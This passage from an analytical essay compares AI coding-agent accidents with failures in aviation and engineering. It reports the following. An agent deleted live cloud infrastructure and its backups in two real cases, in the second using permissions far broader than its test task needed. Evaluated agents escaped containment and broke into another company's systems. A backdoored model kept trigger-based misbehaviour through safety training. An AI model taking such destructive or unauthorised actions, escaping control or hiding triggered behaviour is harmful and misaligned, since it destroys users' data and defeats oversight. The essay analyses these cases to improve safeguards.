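Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. He used a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what exists. The file was on his old computer, so the tool had no record of the existing equipment and began to build duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and then gave it an archive containing the old file. He did not notice that the agent had started using that file, which listed the live course platform. When the agent used the tool to delete everything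 on the list, it deleted the platform too.

| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Keeping projects separate | Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised against it |
| Limited permissions | The agent was able to delete live equipment |
| Human approval | He saw that a deletion was coming but thought it covered only the duplicates |
| Backups | The same deletion removed the automatic copies |

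Two and a half years of students' work disappeared. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which at first had only produced duplicates. The mistake led to data loss because one command could reach both the database and its backups, and because the man approving the work was wrong about which file was in use.

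Grigorev blamed himself. He now runs every destructive command personally, keeps backups that the tool does not control, and tests daily that one can be restored. A reader asked whether he would have written a post if he had deleted everything by hand. The question is fair because a careless person with the same permissions could have done as much damage, and most of his new safeguards would also protect against that person.

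Two months later, on 24 April, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was working on a task in a test environment. It used an access token with broad permissions and deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The backups were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

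The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more weight on the broad permissions, the lack of any confirmation step and the location of the backups. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no time to undo one made by software. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and now allows the same 48 hours for both kinds of deletion.

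### Where the comparison holds

Several safeguards on an AI system may come from one supplier or one method. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the theory of layered safeguards to seven ways of making AI safe, though they do not discuss particular accidents. They tentatively conclude that many of these methods could fail under the same conditions. For example, one method uses a second model to judge the first model's answers. Developers may build both from the same starting model, which could give them the same blind spots. A company's unwillingness to pay for safety could also defeat several methods at once. The analysis is theoretical, so it cannot show how often such joint failures would happen.

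People who check an agent's work are in a similar position to Uber's operator, because most of what they see is correct. Suppose that an agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is destructive. The reviewer will meet one about every

10,000 / 200 = 50 days

Unlike a driver, the reviewer can usually stop and think, but extra time does not help much without an independent way to see what a command will affect. Grigorev had time to think, and the deletion looked reasonable to him.

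Barkett and colleagues make the broadest comparison. They use Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX to identify four conditions that let organisations drift towards disaster: pressure to produce, confidence based on past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. They find all four in the leading AI companies, which largely write and apply their own safety rules. They want each stage of a release to require fresh evidence of safety, and they want safety staff to be protected from being overruled by managers who are under pressure to release.

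All three of Barkett and colleagues' cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under such conditions avoid one. Barkett and colleagues admit this, and also that their evidence fits companies that are learning as they go. They propose checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new findings about risk, which would probably mean they are learning, or after a competitor's releases, which would probably mean standards are slipping. Nobody has yet done this study, so the four conditions are reasons to look closely at AI companies but don't show that their standards are slipping.

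### Where it breaks down

Ice and birds do not search for an aircraft's weak points, but people who attack AI systems do. Suppose that one input in 10,000 gets past every safeguard. That may be tolerable if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who tries 10,000 at random has a

1 − (9,999/10,000)^10,000 = 63 per cent

chance of finding at least one, and a skilled attacker will not choose at random. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that critical industries already plan for attackers, by defining the worst attack that a system must withstand. This is harder when the AI itself looks for a way through. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which agents undergoing evaluation escaped their containment by combining several security flaws and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. No O-ring could do that. The difference makes the accident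 record a poor guide to the odds, but it strengthens the case for safeguards that do not share a weakness.

Aviation also has flight recorders and a century of failures to study, while AI companies have few agreed standards and change their products constantly. But Macrae's history suggests that investigations can start before a field has much experience. The first independent investigation of an air crash took place in 1912, when aviation had little experience either, and investigators helped build the record of failures that AI lacks. Investigators can already use computer logs to find out what an AI agent did, but seldom why it did it.

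A model may behave well in tests and badly in use, and of its differences from the systems in these accidents, this is the hardest to address. A realistic test would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's guidance units, but even a realistic test may not expose a fault in a model. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who did not know the trigger could have missed it.

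Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are a partial answer, because a guard does not depend on how the model behaved in a test. Railway's 48-hour delay would postpone a deletion whether the agent was confused, under an attacker's control or acting on a hidden trigger. It would not stop an agent from copying the data and sending it to someone else.
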